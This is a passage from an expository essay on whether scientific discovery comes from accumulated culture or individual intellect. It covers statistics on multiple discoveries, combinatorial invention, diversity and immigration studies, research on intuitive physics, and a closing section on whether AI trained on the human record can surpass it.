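Here μ (mu) is the average number of discoverers, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. If μ is 1, the discovery has a 37 per cent chance of being missed, a 37 per cent chance of having one discoverer and a 26 per cent chance of having more than one.

The historian Derek de Solla Price had already compared these proportions with Merton's list in 1963:

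| Independent discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries if μ = 1 | Cases on Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 8 |

Merton's cases are therefore roughly what we would expect if scientists missed more than a third of the discoveries within their reach. Even a long list of discoveries made independently by more than one scientist cannot show that discoveries are inevitable, because it leaves out the discoveries nobody made.

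The 37 per cent, however, is an estimate that depends on the model, because the list provides no figures for the first two rows and several different models can fit the rest. Simonton's later simulations all produced the same distribution of multiples but gave different figures for how many discoveries people miss. The eight cases with six or more discoverers also suggest that some discoveries were much easier to make than others. A discovery missed in one decade can also be made in a later one. If μ is 1 in each decade, the chance that nobody succeeds in three decades is e⁻³, or 5 per cent. The chance model is a good argument against the claim that a discovery had to come when it did, but a weak one against the claim that somebody would have made it eventually.

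### Counting multiples

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that estimate how common multiples are among discoveries in general, which lists of famous cases do not show. When Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said this had happened on their current project. Since the average project was presumably about half finished, Clancy doubles this figure and estimates the risk at about 2.5 per cent per project. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out protein structures and found that 2.9 per cent of the structures had independent discoverers. Multiples seem much rarer among patents. Between 1998 and 2014 the American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who invented something first, equal to about 0.02 per cent of the number of patents.

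Multiple invention is more common among famous inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of these, he found more than one plausible description of the idea, serious attempt or success. For 72, or 38 per cent, more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. Clancy thinks this is because important problems attract more people, and the protein data support him. Structures with independent discoverers received an average of 26 citations in the next five years, compared with 17 for the others.

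Potter's high figure, that 38 per cent of successful inventions are multiples, implies a μ of about 0.9, at which people would still miss about 41 per cent of similar inventions. They probably miss fewer than this because, as Merton argued, news of one success stops other attempts that would have succeeded.

Clancy estimates how long it might take for someone else to have a missed idea. If the chance of this is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has had the idea after 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, this falls to 12 per cent. He concludes that the main lines of science would survive the loss of any one discovery, but many details would not. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter's list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, but he did not count them separately.

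Politics has occasionally separated scientists who started from much the same knowledge. In the First World War, citations of work from the other side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research subjects moved further apart each year. The Cold War lasted much longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he consulted a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. Andrei Kolmogorov had started a school of mathematics in Moscow that had no American equivalent. If the common stock had determined what people would discover next, the two countries should have stayed closer together. But the most important results may have crossed the border or been found on both sides, and nobody seems to have checked this systematically.

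### Inventions as combinations

If inventors mostly combine things that already exist, several of them might arrive at the same invention. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman based a theory of economic growth on this kind of combination. In its simplest form, each new idea is a pair of old ones, and n ideas make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and 1,000 make almost half a million. Every successful pair joins the stock and can form further pairs, so there are soon more possible pairs than people can try. Weitzman concluded that a society would eventually have more promising combinations than resources to develop them.

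Brian Arthur, another economist, describes an invention as a link between a need and an effect that could meet it. The link usually creates further problems, which the inventor solves with existing components or by inventing new ones. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested part of this idea in a simulation published in 2006. Their program wired simple logic circuits together at random, kept any combination that met one of a list of needs, and used it as a component in later combinations. It eventually built a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. A circuit with the same numbers of inputs and outputs could behave in more than 10 to the power of 177,000 ways, so the program had almost no chance of finding this one in a single guess. It succeeded because simpler circuits met other needs on the list, so it kept them and could build on them. But Arthur and Polak had written the list, so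 the program did not have to identify the needs itself.

Patent records show how often inventors combine technologies. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, measured this using the roughly 161,000 codes that American patent examiners give to the technologies that make an invention new. Between 1790 and 2010, 77 per cent of patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12 per cent of recent ones.

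For the first 80 years, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes grew together. After about 1870 far fewer new codes appeared, but inventors went on finding new combinations at the same rate. Throughout the two centuries, about 60 per cent of new patents combined codes in a way that no earlier patent had. The combinations were often modest. In about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes come from the same broad class of technology. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, which helped to found the biotechnology industry, has 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

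This is strong evidence that most patented inventions have familiar components. It tells us much less about how anyone thought of them, because almost anything new will look like a combination if the vocabulary is detailed enough. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs, but Youn and colleagues found that inventors return to old combinations far more often than they would in a random search. Training, demand or careful thought could be directing them to this very small part of what is possible, but we can't tell which from the codes.

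### Who meets whom

If inventors combine ideas from other people, they should invent more where they meet a greater variety of people. Posch, Schulz and Henrich (2026), in *How Cultural Diversity Drives Innovation*, tested this in American counties between 1850 and 1940, using surnames as a rough guide to people's backgrounds and skills. They measured diversity by entropy:

E = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of residents with surname k. A county with four equally common surnames scores 2. If 97 per cent of residents had the first surname and 1 per cent had each of the others, the score would be only 0.24.

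Inventive counties might attract immigrants, so a correlation between surname diversity and patents would be weak evidence that diversity causes invention. Posch, Schulz and Henrich therefore used differences in diversity that arose from which immigrants were arriving in America in a given period and which counties were attracting newcomers at the time. The same arrivals could increase diversity in one county and reduce it in another where their surname was already common. In the 2024 draft, *How Social Structure Drives Innovation*, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised patents per 1,000 residents by 139 per cent of their average, and breakthrough patents by 121 per cent. In 1940 one standard deviation was roughly the difference between Manhattan and a Pennsylvania county 100 miles away.

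People with the same surname patented more when they lived in more diverse counties, so the result does not seem to depend on a few inventive families. Later diversity did not predict earlier patents, which makes it unlikely that invention caused the diversity. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because Manhattan had banks, patent lawyers and customers as well as a diverse population, and the method may not fully separate the effect of diversity from those other advantages.

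Immigration restrictions provide a test in the opposite direction. In 1921 and 1924 the United States introduced quotas to reduce immigration from Eastern and Southern Europe. Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, note that the quotas exempted scientists and students but still discouraged them from coming. In an earlier version, *Immigration, Science and Invention*, Moser and San (2019) used biographies of more than 80,000 American scientists to estimate that 1,170 scientists from these regions were missing from American science by the 1950s. Citing this research, Henrich and Muthukrishna report that patenting fell by two-thirds in 36 fields where such immigrants had been active, and by 62 per cent among American-born scientists.

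The usual explanation is that the Americans lost colleagues and teachers with different ideas. Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) suggest another. They found that patenting fell by 11 per cent among affected inventors and 15 per cent in affected counties, and that it fell most in firms that depended on large workplaces. With fewer workers, a firm has less use for machines and methods designed for large-scale production, and so less reason to invent them. This could explain a fall in factory inventions without any loss of ideas, but it seems less relevant to scientists studying radiation or polymers. Cornejo-Costas and Morrison found a sharp decline in breakthroughs as well as in ordinary patents, which is also hard to attribute to factory size alone.

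Arrivals had the opposite effect. *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014) describes Petra Moser's research on the Jewish scientists who escaped from Germany to America. Patents in their fields rose by 31 per cent, partly because these scientists attracted and trained new researchers.

These studies support the idea of a collective brain, but they are hard to reconcile with the argument from multiples. If the ideas behind the missing scientists' discoveries had been widely available, the Americans should have made those discoveries anyway. The two arguments are compatible only if losing a thousand people with a particular training has a very different effect from losing one of them. That is plausible, because much of the common stock is known only to people who have learned a specialty from one another.

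### Different discoveries under one name

Those who credit individuals can object that many multiples were not the same idea. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley claims that almost every significant technology was invented by two or more teams working independently at nearly the same time. Whether this is true depends on how broadly each invention is described. Potter counts the steam turbine as a multiple, although Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons built different types. He also counts the transistor, because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar device in 1926, long before anyone had materials good enough to make it work. Even by these generous standards, only 55 per cent of the inventions Potter examined were multiples.

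Darwin and Wallace also differed, although both discovered natural selection. Darwin based much of his argument on how breeders select pigeons and cattle, whereas Wallace denied in 1858 that domestic animals were a good guide to wild ones. They later disagreed about whether selection could account for the human mind. Biology might have developed differently with only one of them.

### Unequal output

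Scientists differ enormously in how much they publish. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two and one with ten. Modest differences between people can produce results this unequal, so they need not be evidence of rare ability. William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, argued in 1957 that publishing a paper requires about eight separate things, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and persisting after criticism. If a scientist's output depends on the product of these abilities, someone who is 50 per cent better at each will publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. Early success also brings money, students and attention, which make later success easier.

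Merton thought his theory was compatible with the existence of great scientists. He and Elinor Barber examined some 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and addresses and found at least 32 discoveries that Kelvin later learned others had made too. Thirty other scientists, several of them famous, had made these discoveries between them. On this view, a genius makes many discoveries that would otherwise take many people, even though someone else could have made each one.

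The deaths of leading scientists provide a more direct test, because they remove one person and leave the rest of a field's knowledge in place. In 2010 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported that when eminent life scientists died unexpectedly, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. A later study of 452 such scientists looked at whole fields. Former collaborators published much less in the dead scientist's field, but other researchers published 8 per cent more, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Many of these researchers had not worked in the field before.

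After star scientists died, other people did important work in their fields, apparently on different lines. Important work should have become rarer if the stars were irreplaceable, and their deaths should have made little difference if they were merely the first to reach ideas that everyone was about to have. One person can evidently influence which ideas a whole field tries, sometimes by discouraging the alternatives.

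### Who becomes an inventor

Nearly all the children in Stanley's study were very able, so their patents could not be used to compare the effects of ability and upbringing in the population as a whole. Two larger projects made that comparison possible. In one, published in 2019, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked the patents of 1.2 million American inventors to tax records. Children of the richest 1 per cent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children of parents with below-median incomes. The researchers also had mathematics scores, from about the age of eight, for children who had attended school in New York. High scorers were more likely to become inventors, especially if their families were well off, but the scores explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children.

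Contact with inventors seemed to matter a great deal. Children who moved to an inventive area were more likely to become inventors if they moved young. They also tended to invent the same kinds of thing as the adults around them. Among people living in Boston, for example, those who had grown up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent computer technology, and those from Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular field if women in their area did so, but inventions by local men had no such effect. Neither a general intellect nor better schools can explain such specific patterns.

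The Finnish economists Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen, with Philippe Aghion and Ufuk Akcigit, combined patent and income records with the intelligence tests that young Finnish men take for military service. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even compared with brothers close to them in age. The effect of parents' income shrank greatly but did not disappear once the researchers allowed for the men's scores and their parents' education. A high score made more difference to men whose fathers had higher incomes.

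Ability looks more important in the Finnish study than in the American one, but this may be partly because the tests were given at different ages. A conscript's score already reflects his schooling, so the Finnish study may attribute some of culture's effect to ability. One mathematics test at the age of eight is a poor measure of adult ability, so the American study may attribute some of ability's effect to culture. Both studies found that ability and surroundings matter, and that each matters more when the other is favourable.

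### Noticing an aeroplane

In their draft, Posch and colleagues use an American radar patent to illustrate how people with different backgrounds combine their ideas. In 1930 the engineer Lawrence Hyland was testing a radio receiver in an aircraft when he noticed that the signal grew louder and quieter whenever another plane flew overhead. He mentioned this to a colleague, Leo Young. Eight years earlier, Young and the physicist Albert Taylor had been sending a high-frequency signal across the Potomac River when the tone doubled in volume and Young saw a ship passing. He and Taylor wrote a report on using radio to detect ships, but the US Navy ignored it. In 1933 the three men applied for a patent on a system for detecting objects by radio, but the Navy refused them $5,000 to continue, calling the project "a wild dream".

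Posch and colleagues emphasise that luck and conversation contributed much more than foresight. Many engineers and physicists already understood the relevant physics, and researchers in several other countries developed radar independently in the same decade. High-frequency transmitters, sensitive receivers and metal aircraft had made radar possible. The common stock explains very well why radar appeared in the 1930s and what its inventors made it from.

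But a radio engineer could easily have treated a fluctuating signal as a nuisance, and the Navy's officials had the report and saw no use for it. Hyland asked what was causing the interference, and Young connected it with a ship he had seen eight years before. Developing the theory of natural selection took the same kind of attention. Patrick Matthew described its main idea in 1831, in the appendix to a book on growing timber for warships, and almost nobody noticed, whereas Darwin spent 20 years finding out what it could explain.

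## Whether scientific training replaces untutored intuition

A biology student can now learn the main results of Darwin's work in a term, but it is less clear what happens to the student's earlier ideas. If training makes scientific thinking as automatic as reading, those ideas should no longer interfere, even when scientists have to answer quickly.

### Balls and coins

The best-known errors are about motion. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects, such as a ball shot through a curved tube lying flat on a table. The ball follows the bend because the wall of the tube pushes it sideways. Once it leaves the tube, nothing pushes it sideways, so it travels in a straight line. Many students thought it would keep curving. Over half showed striking misconceptions about motion,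 including many who had taken physics. Across several studies of such problems, about 36 per cent of all participants and 49 per cent of those with no formal training in physics drew a curve.

In 1982 John Clement reported a similar problem, in which he asked engineering students to draw the forces on a tossed coin after it had left the hand and while it was still rising. Apart from a little air resistance, the only force is gravity, but most students added an upward force from the throw. Nearly nine in ten were wrong before a course in mechanics, and about three-quarters were still wrong after one.

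If a coin is thrown straight up at 5 metres a second, gravity reduces its upward speed by about 10 metres a second every second. The coin is rising at 2.5 metres a second after a quarter of a second, stops after half a second, and is falling at 2.5 metres a second a quarter of a second later. Its velocity changes at the same rate throughout, even at the top. If the acceleration fell to zero there and stayed at zero, the coin would hang in the air. Students often answer that the acceleration at the top is zero, and Wittmann and Hawkins explain in *New ways of investigating the canonical coin toss acceleration problem* that these students are describing the coin's velocity instead.

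### A theory or a collection of hunches?

McCloskey thought these errors came from an intuitive theory much like the medieval theory of impetus. Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, denies that beginners have a theory. He thinks they have many small pieces of knowledge from everyday experience, such as "more effort gets a bigger result" or "movement dies away", and that the details of a problem determine which pieces come to mind. In one of his interviews, a student correctly explained that only gravity acts on a ball in flight. When asked what happens at the top of its path, the same student described an upward force from the throw that gravity gradually overcomes.

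People's predictions about motion are often inconsistent, which they shouldn't be if people apply a single theory. People who expect a ball to curve after it leaves a curved tube will correctly predict that water leaves a coiled garden hose in a straight line. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) found in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* that adults also judge the ball's path better when they see it moving than when they see a still picture. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball as it left the tube. The catching result is the weakest of these as evidence against a theory, because people may use different knowledge to catch a ball than to answer questions.

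Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to children aged 4 to 12 and to college students. The youngest children did as well as the students, and school-age children did worse. The expectation of a curved path therefore does not seem to be present from the start, and children may pick it up as they get older.

In written tests by Hecht and Bertamini (2000), up to half of the participants thought that a ball would keep accelerating after it left the thrower's hand. This error does not fit the theory of impetus either, because a ball carried by a force that is running out should slow down.

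Some evidence does suggest a more systematic bias. When a moving object suddenly vanishes, people tend to remember it as having travelled slightly further than it did. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* says the path they remember fits impetus better than Newton's laws. Wrong answers to physics questions also cluster around a few alternatives, which would not happen if people were guessing. But diSessa can explain the clusters too, because people who all throw balls and push furniture will pick up many of the same pieces of knowledge. His account also fits the way people's answers change from one problem to another better than the idea that they hold a single theory.

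Whichever account is right, years of throwing and catching do not teach most people Newton's laws. People have plenty of experience to apply their general intellect to, but they usually reach the wrong conclusion. Even to understand something as familiar as a thrown ball, they seem to need the physics that others have already worked out.

### What a physics course changes

A teacher's explanation of the physics is often not enough to replace students' intuitions. In 1985 Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes reported that conventional courses in Arizona had changed students' beliefs about motion very little, and that students made essentially the same gain under four professors with very different styles. Hestenes and other colleagues later developed the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test about motion that uses everyday language and requires no calculation. In one question, a heavy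 truck collides with a small car. Many people answer that the truck exerts the greater force, although the two forces are equal.

Each question has five possible answers, so guessing would average 20 per cent. The wrong answers are based on what students said in interviews, so someone who reads the questions carefully but does not think in Newton's terms may score below that.

Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, used this test and an earlier version of it to compare 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. Raw improvements are hard to compare, because a class that starts at 80 per cent has less room to improve than one that starts at 20. Hake therefore divided each class's improvement by the largest improvement it could have made:

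g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Here pre and post are the class's average percentages before and after the course, and g is the normalised gain. A class that goes from 20 to 40 per cent and one that goes from 80 to 85 both have a normalised gain of 0.25, because each has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. In Hake's data the normalised gain was almost uncorrelated with the starting score, so it is a fairer way to compare classes than raw improvement.

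The 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures, had an average gain of 0.23. The other 48 had an average of 0.48. In these, students worked through problems that were designed to improve their understanding, discussed them with other students or a teacher, and found out straight away whether they were right. For a class that starts at 45 per cent and so has 55 points left to gain, the two averages lead to these results:

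- Traditional course: 45 + 0.23 × 55 = 57.65, or about 58 per cent.
- Interactive course: 45 + 0.48 × 55 = 71.4, or about 71 per cent.

Hake relied on teachers to send him their results, and he warned that those with disappointing results were less likely to do so. The teachers who tried new methods may also have been more enthusiastic, or have spent more time on concepts. Any of these would exaggerate the benefit of interactive teaching. However, Hake did receive some disappointing results: seven of the interactive courses had gains below 0.3, as did every traditional course. Interactive teaching does not seem to have weakened problem-solving. In the 30 courses with scores on a second test, which required some mathematics, classes that did well on concepts also did well on problems.

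Even so, none of the 62 courses closed as much as 70 per cent of the gap. Students evidently do not learn Newton's laws just by listening to a lecture. The better courses made them reason with the inherited ideas and find where their own answers went wrong, but someone who already knew the physics had to choose the problems. Inherited knowledge and individual reasoning both contributed to these gains, and Hake's comparison cannot separate their effects.

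### Experts in a hurry

People who pass such tests might still have their old ideas. To find out, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 college students in *Ghosts of Theories Past* to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Science and intuition agree on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". The two kinds were about equally long and covered the same relationships, in ten subjects from astronomy to fractions.

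Students were less accurate in all ten subjects when science and intuition conflicted. They were also slower, although the delay was not statistically reliable in every subject. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that learning science suppresses earlier theories but does not replace them. The version of the study they published in 2012 tested 150 students, according to Scientific American.

Students are a poor test of this conclusion because many of them have not learned the science. They judged statements about mechanics that conflict with intuition correctly only half the time, no better than chance. Shtulman and Valcarcel expected more conflict in subjects that people learn later, such as mechanics and evolution, and reported a longer delay there. But their figures for the separate subjects show a shorter average delay in the subjects learned later (about 0.30 seconds) than in those learned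 earlier (about 0.38 seconds).

Shtulman and Harrington (2016) found that the conflict between science and intuition persisted in adults with an average age of 65, more than four decades after they would have learned the science. Experts provide a better test. Science professors in the same research were more accurate than other people but had the same difficulty with statements that conflict with intuition. However, many of the statements were outside the professors' fields, and a physicist may not have thought about germs or inheritance since school.

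*An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette et al., 2021) tested 25 physicists on statements about physics and biology. The table compares their results with some of the students' results from 2011. The two studies used different statements, so the useful comparisons are within each row.

| | Correct when science and intuition agree | Correct when they conflict | Delay when they conflict |
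|---|---|---|---|
| Students, fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 seconds |
| Students, matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 seconds |
| Students, mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 seconds |
| Physicists, physics | 96% | 81% | 0.64 seconds |
| Physicists, biology | 90% | 76% | 0.27 seconds |

The physicists' delay was more than twice as long in physics as in biology, whereas it should have been shorter in physics if they were slow only because they were out of practice. The physics statements may have been harder, since the physicists took longer over all of them, but lack of practice is still an unlikely explanation.

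Young children tend to think that moving things such as clouds are alive and that plants are not. In *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) asked adults to decide quickly whether various things were alive. Undergraduates were slower and less accurate for plants than for animals. Biology professors had less trouble with plants than the undergraduates did, but their results for plants and animals still differed. According to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, the professors were not much better than the undergraduates with non-living things such as clouds and rivers. Coley and Tanner (2015) raise the possibility that university teaching even strengthens some intuitions among biology students who explain living things by their purposes or by comparison with people.

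Scientists usually reject purpose-based explanations of non-living nature, such as the claim that the Earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked physical scientists to judge such explanations with and without time pressure. The scientists accepted more of the wrong ones when they had to hurry, though fewer than college students did. But The Psychologist reports that academics in the humanities did no worse than the scientists, so scientific training does not seem to be what protected the scientists from these errors. A long education may have helped both groups, or people who are careful with such statements may be more likely to become academics.

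### What causes the delay?

A delay in confirming scientific statements that conflict with intuition rules out the idea that science completely erases earlier beliefs and leaves these statements as easy to confirm as intuitive ones. But the delay doesn't show that an old theory is competing with the new one. People are slower to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, although they don't have a childhood theory that penguins are something else. Penguins take longer because they are atypical birds, and people may be slow to confirm that moss is alive because most of them see it as an atypical living thing.

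Some statements may take longer to judge because the correct reasoning has an extra step. People can see that 12/13 is greater than 1/13 by comparing 12 with 1, but to see that 1/13 is greater than 1/30, they have to remember that a larger number on the bottom makes a fraction smaller. Other statements use words that have both a scientific and an everyday meaning. "Clouds have weight" is true in physics, but a cloud has no weight in the everyday sense of being heavy to lift, so a reader needs time to decide which meaning is intended.

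Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried to remove the delay by teaching. They gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial about either life or matter, which explained the science and corrected common mistakes. The students judged statements about both subjects before and after the tutorial. In the subject they had just studied, their accuracy on statements that conflict with intuition rose from 81 to 92 per cent, and the gap between this and their accuracy on statements that agree with intuition shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The gap did not shrink in the other subject. The students took an average of 0.12 seconds longer to judge statements that conflict with intuition, and the tutorial did not reduce this delay. The delay shortened slightly with practice, but by the same amount in both subjects.

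In another experiment, diagrams like those in science textbooks also made students more accurate without making them faster. These results are good evidence that the delay does not come from ignorance of the science. They are consistent with a conflict between two ideas, but the delay could also occur because plants are not typical living things, which a seven-minute tutorial would not change.

When people in brain scanners correctly answer questions that go against intuition, such as whether a large ball falls at the same rate as a small one, activity increases in the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. These regions help people notice errors and hold back responses. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* (2022) suggests that the increase occurs "presumably because" people must inhibit the intuitive answer. But the same regions become active in many kinds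 of difficult task, so the scans could look much the same if counterintuitive statements were harder for some other reason.

People with Alzheimer's disease often accept purpose-based explanations that healthy people of the same age reject, even when they have plenty of time. Shtulman and Young attribute this to a loss of inhibition. Either the intuitive answers were still available after a lifetime of knowing better, or the patients could easily produce them again. But the disease also damages knowledge, so the patients may have lost some of the science they knew as well as the ability to hold back intuitive answers.

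### A learned layer or a successful override?

On the cultural view, scientific training adds learned ideas to a mind that otherwise changes very little. Those who credit a general intellect can answer that experts override their intuitions and usually get the answer right, as the physicists did on four out of five of the difficult physics statements. The two views differ on where the right answer comes from, but both fit the delays, because both hold that the expert has an old answer and a new one.

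The tutorial results support the cultural view because the students improved in the subject they had just been taught. If they had merely been thinking more carefully, their answers about matter should have improved as much as their answers about life. The humanities academics are evidence for something more general, since they lacked the scientists' training but resisted purpose-based explanations equally well. Together, these results suggest that people need specific knowledge to find the right answer, and some general ability or habit of care to prefer it when an easier one comes to mind.

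The experts' delays also count against the idea that scientific training becomes as automatic as reading, at least for statements like these. In the best-known test of automatic reading, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slower when the word "red" is printed in green, because they cannot help reading it. An equivalent test would ask physicists which answer an untrained person would give, and check whether Newton's answer interferes. The studies of experts asked only for the scientific answer, so physics could be partly automatic without the studies detecting it.

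A half-second delay does not show that an expert's understanding is shallow. A better measure is what someone can do with a concept, such as predict a new case or find the mistake in a calculation. An engineer who hesitates over the ball in the tube can still plan a spacecraft's route to Saturn, because she has months to work, writes the equations down and has colleagues who check them.

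## Whether AI trained on the human record can go beyond it

An engineer who plans a route to Saturn relies on laws of motion that other people worked out, and so does a language model, whose training text includes textbooks that explain them. By late 2026, however, language models were also writing proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. Such a proof might recombine the record by joining published ideas for the first time, or extend it by taking a published method further than its inventors did. It might also depend on something that the model learned from practice and that no text contained, and to that extent the model would be working without the record.

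### Library, language or practice

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models belong with writing, print and internet search as technologies that give people access to what others have found out, and are not primarily intelligent agents. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), their co-author, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, compares the fear of runaway language models to nightmares about library catalogues.

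Their argument starts from pretraining. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts it to make the real text as probable as possible on average. An average favours common cases. Suppose that 99 per cent of the text is about familiar situations, and that some adjustment would reduce the model's error there by 0.01 but increase it by 0.9 in unfamiliar ones. The average error would change by

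0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × 0.9 = −0.0009,

so training would favour the adjustment, although it makes the model much worse at anything unusual. Farrell and his co-authors therefore expect models to do worst in situations that are rare in the training text or entirely new. Farrell and Shalizi repeat this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, although they concentrate on language models and leave aside scientific uses of AI such as protein folding.

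Models sometimes face this trade-off, but not always. A pupil who has learned to add can add numbers she has never seen without getting worse at familiar sums. How well a model handles new cases depends on what it had to learn to predict the old ones.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, think that an AI trained on the human record had to learn a great deal from it. They regard a vocabulary as a collection of abstractions that earlier speakers discovered and that are much easier to learn than to invent. One of their examples is the deaf Nicaraguans who never worked out a counting system. A powerful learner that has to predict recipes, love letters and scientific papers does best if it learns the structure behind them, including what causes what. In Heyes's terms, it gets mills (ways of thinking) from the text as well as grist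 (the knowledge they process), and it can use those mills on material that no text describes.

Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues conclude that language is for communicating and not for thinking, because the brain's language areas are not active when people do sums or consider what someone else believes. Lupyan and colleagues answer that language may help build an ability that later works without it. They cite people who lost language after a stroke and then had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. They propose training similar networks with and without language and comparing them on non-verbal tasks, and they predict that the networks without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other people's thoughts. Without that comparison, the success of language models is evidence that language can be enough for a powerful learner, but not that it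 is necessary. The learner also matters, since older word-prediction programs trained on plenty of text and did not gain comparable abilities.

A third explanation is that models gain new competence from practice, through reinforcement learning. Shalizi allows for this in a footnote, where he writes that developers can train a model to depart from the patterns of its text and that the possibilities are "huge". If a model solves a certain problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

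1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.47.

Training then makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely. After enough rounds, the model may solve the problem nearly every time and use the same steps in harder ones, although no text contained the solution. But if it succeeds only once in a million attempts, 64 attempts will almost certainly all fail, and it will learn nothing. Pretraining therefore has to make success likely enough first that at least one of the attempts works.

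Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether such training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had a great many, so the original models could apparently already produce the solutions. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and found that it could then solve some problems that the original could not, however many attempts the original had. Both results could be right if short training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and long training adds new ones. Current models are far larger than any in these studies, and companies publish little about how they train them.

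### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest case of competence without a human record. Its makers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. It learned as follows:

1. The program plays against itself, at first more or less at random.
2. Before each move, it searches possible continuations. A neural network guides the search by estimating which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
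3. After the game, training brings the network's estimates closer to the moves that the search preferred and to the actual result.
4. The better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

The quantity that training reduces is, apart from a small technical term,

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ.

Here z is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's forecast of it. For each move a, πₐ is the share of the search that went to that move and pₐ is the probability the network had given it. None of these numbers comes from a human player.

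After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, a leading chess program that people had refined for years. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games and lost 6. It also found many of the standard human openings on its own, so at least in chess, a learner with no access to human chess culture can recover part of it and go further.

Chess suits this method unusually well. The rules are complete, a computer can play millions of games in a few hours, every game has a definite result, and the opponent always matches the learner's strength. Biologists don't have a complete set of rules for how cells behave, and they may wait weeks for one result. Mathematics is somewhere in between, because a computer can check a proof but can't as easily measure whether the theorem was worth proving.

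### From teapots to unfamiliar games

In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik reported some of the best early evidence for comparing language models to libraries. They asked children, adults and language models whether to use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. Of the three, people most associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot's round base would work. On problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time and adults about 95 per cent. GPT-4 did so about three-quarters of the time, and the other models did worse. The models were much closer to people when asked only which objects go together.

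The models in that study are now old, and even then GPT-4 was not far behind the children. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions, is a harder test of the same kind of ability. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and people can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which is the fair basis for comparing models, and 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

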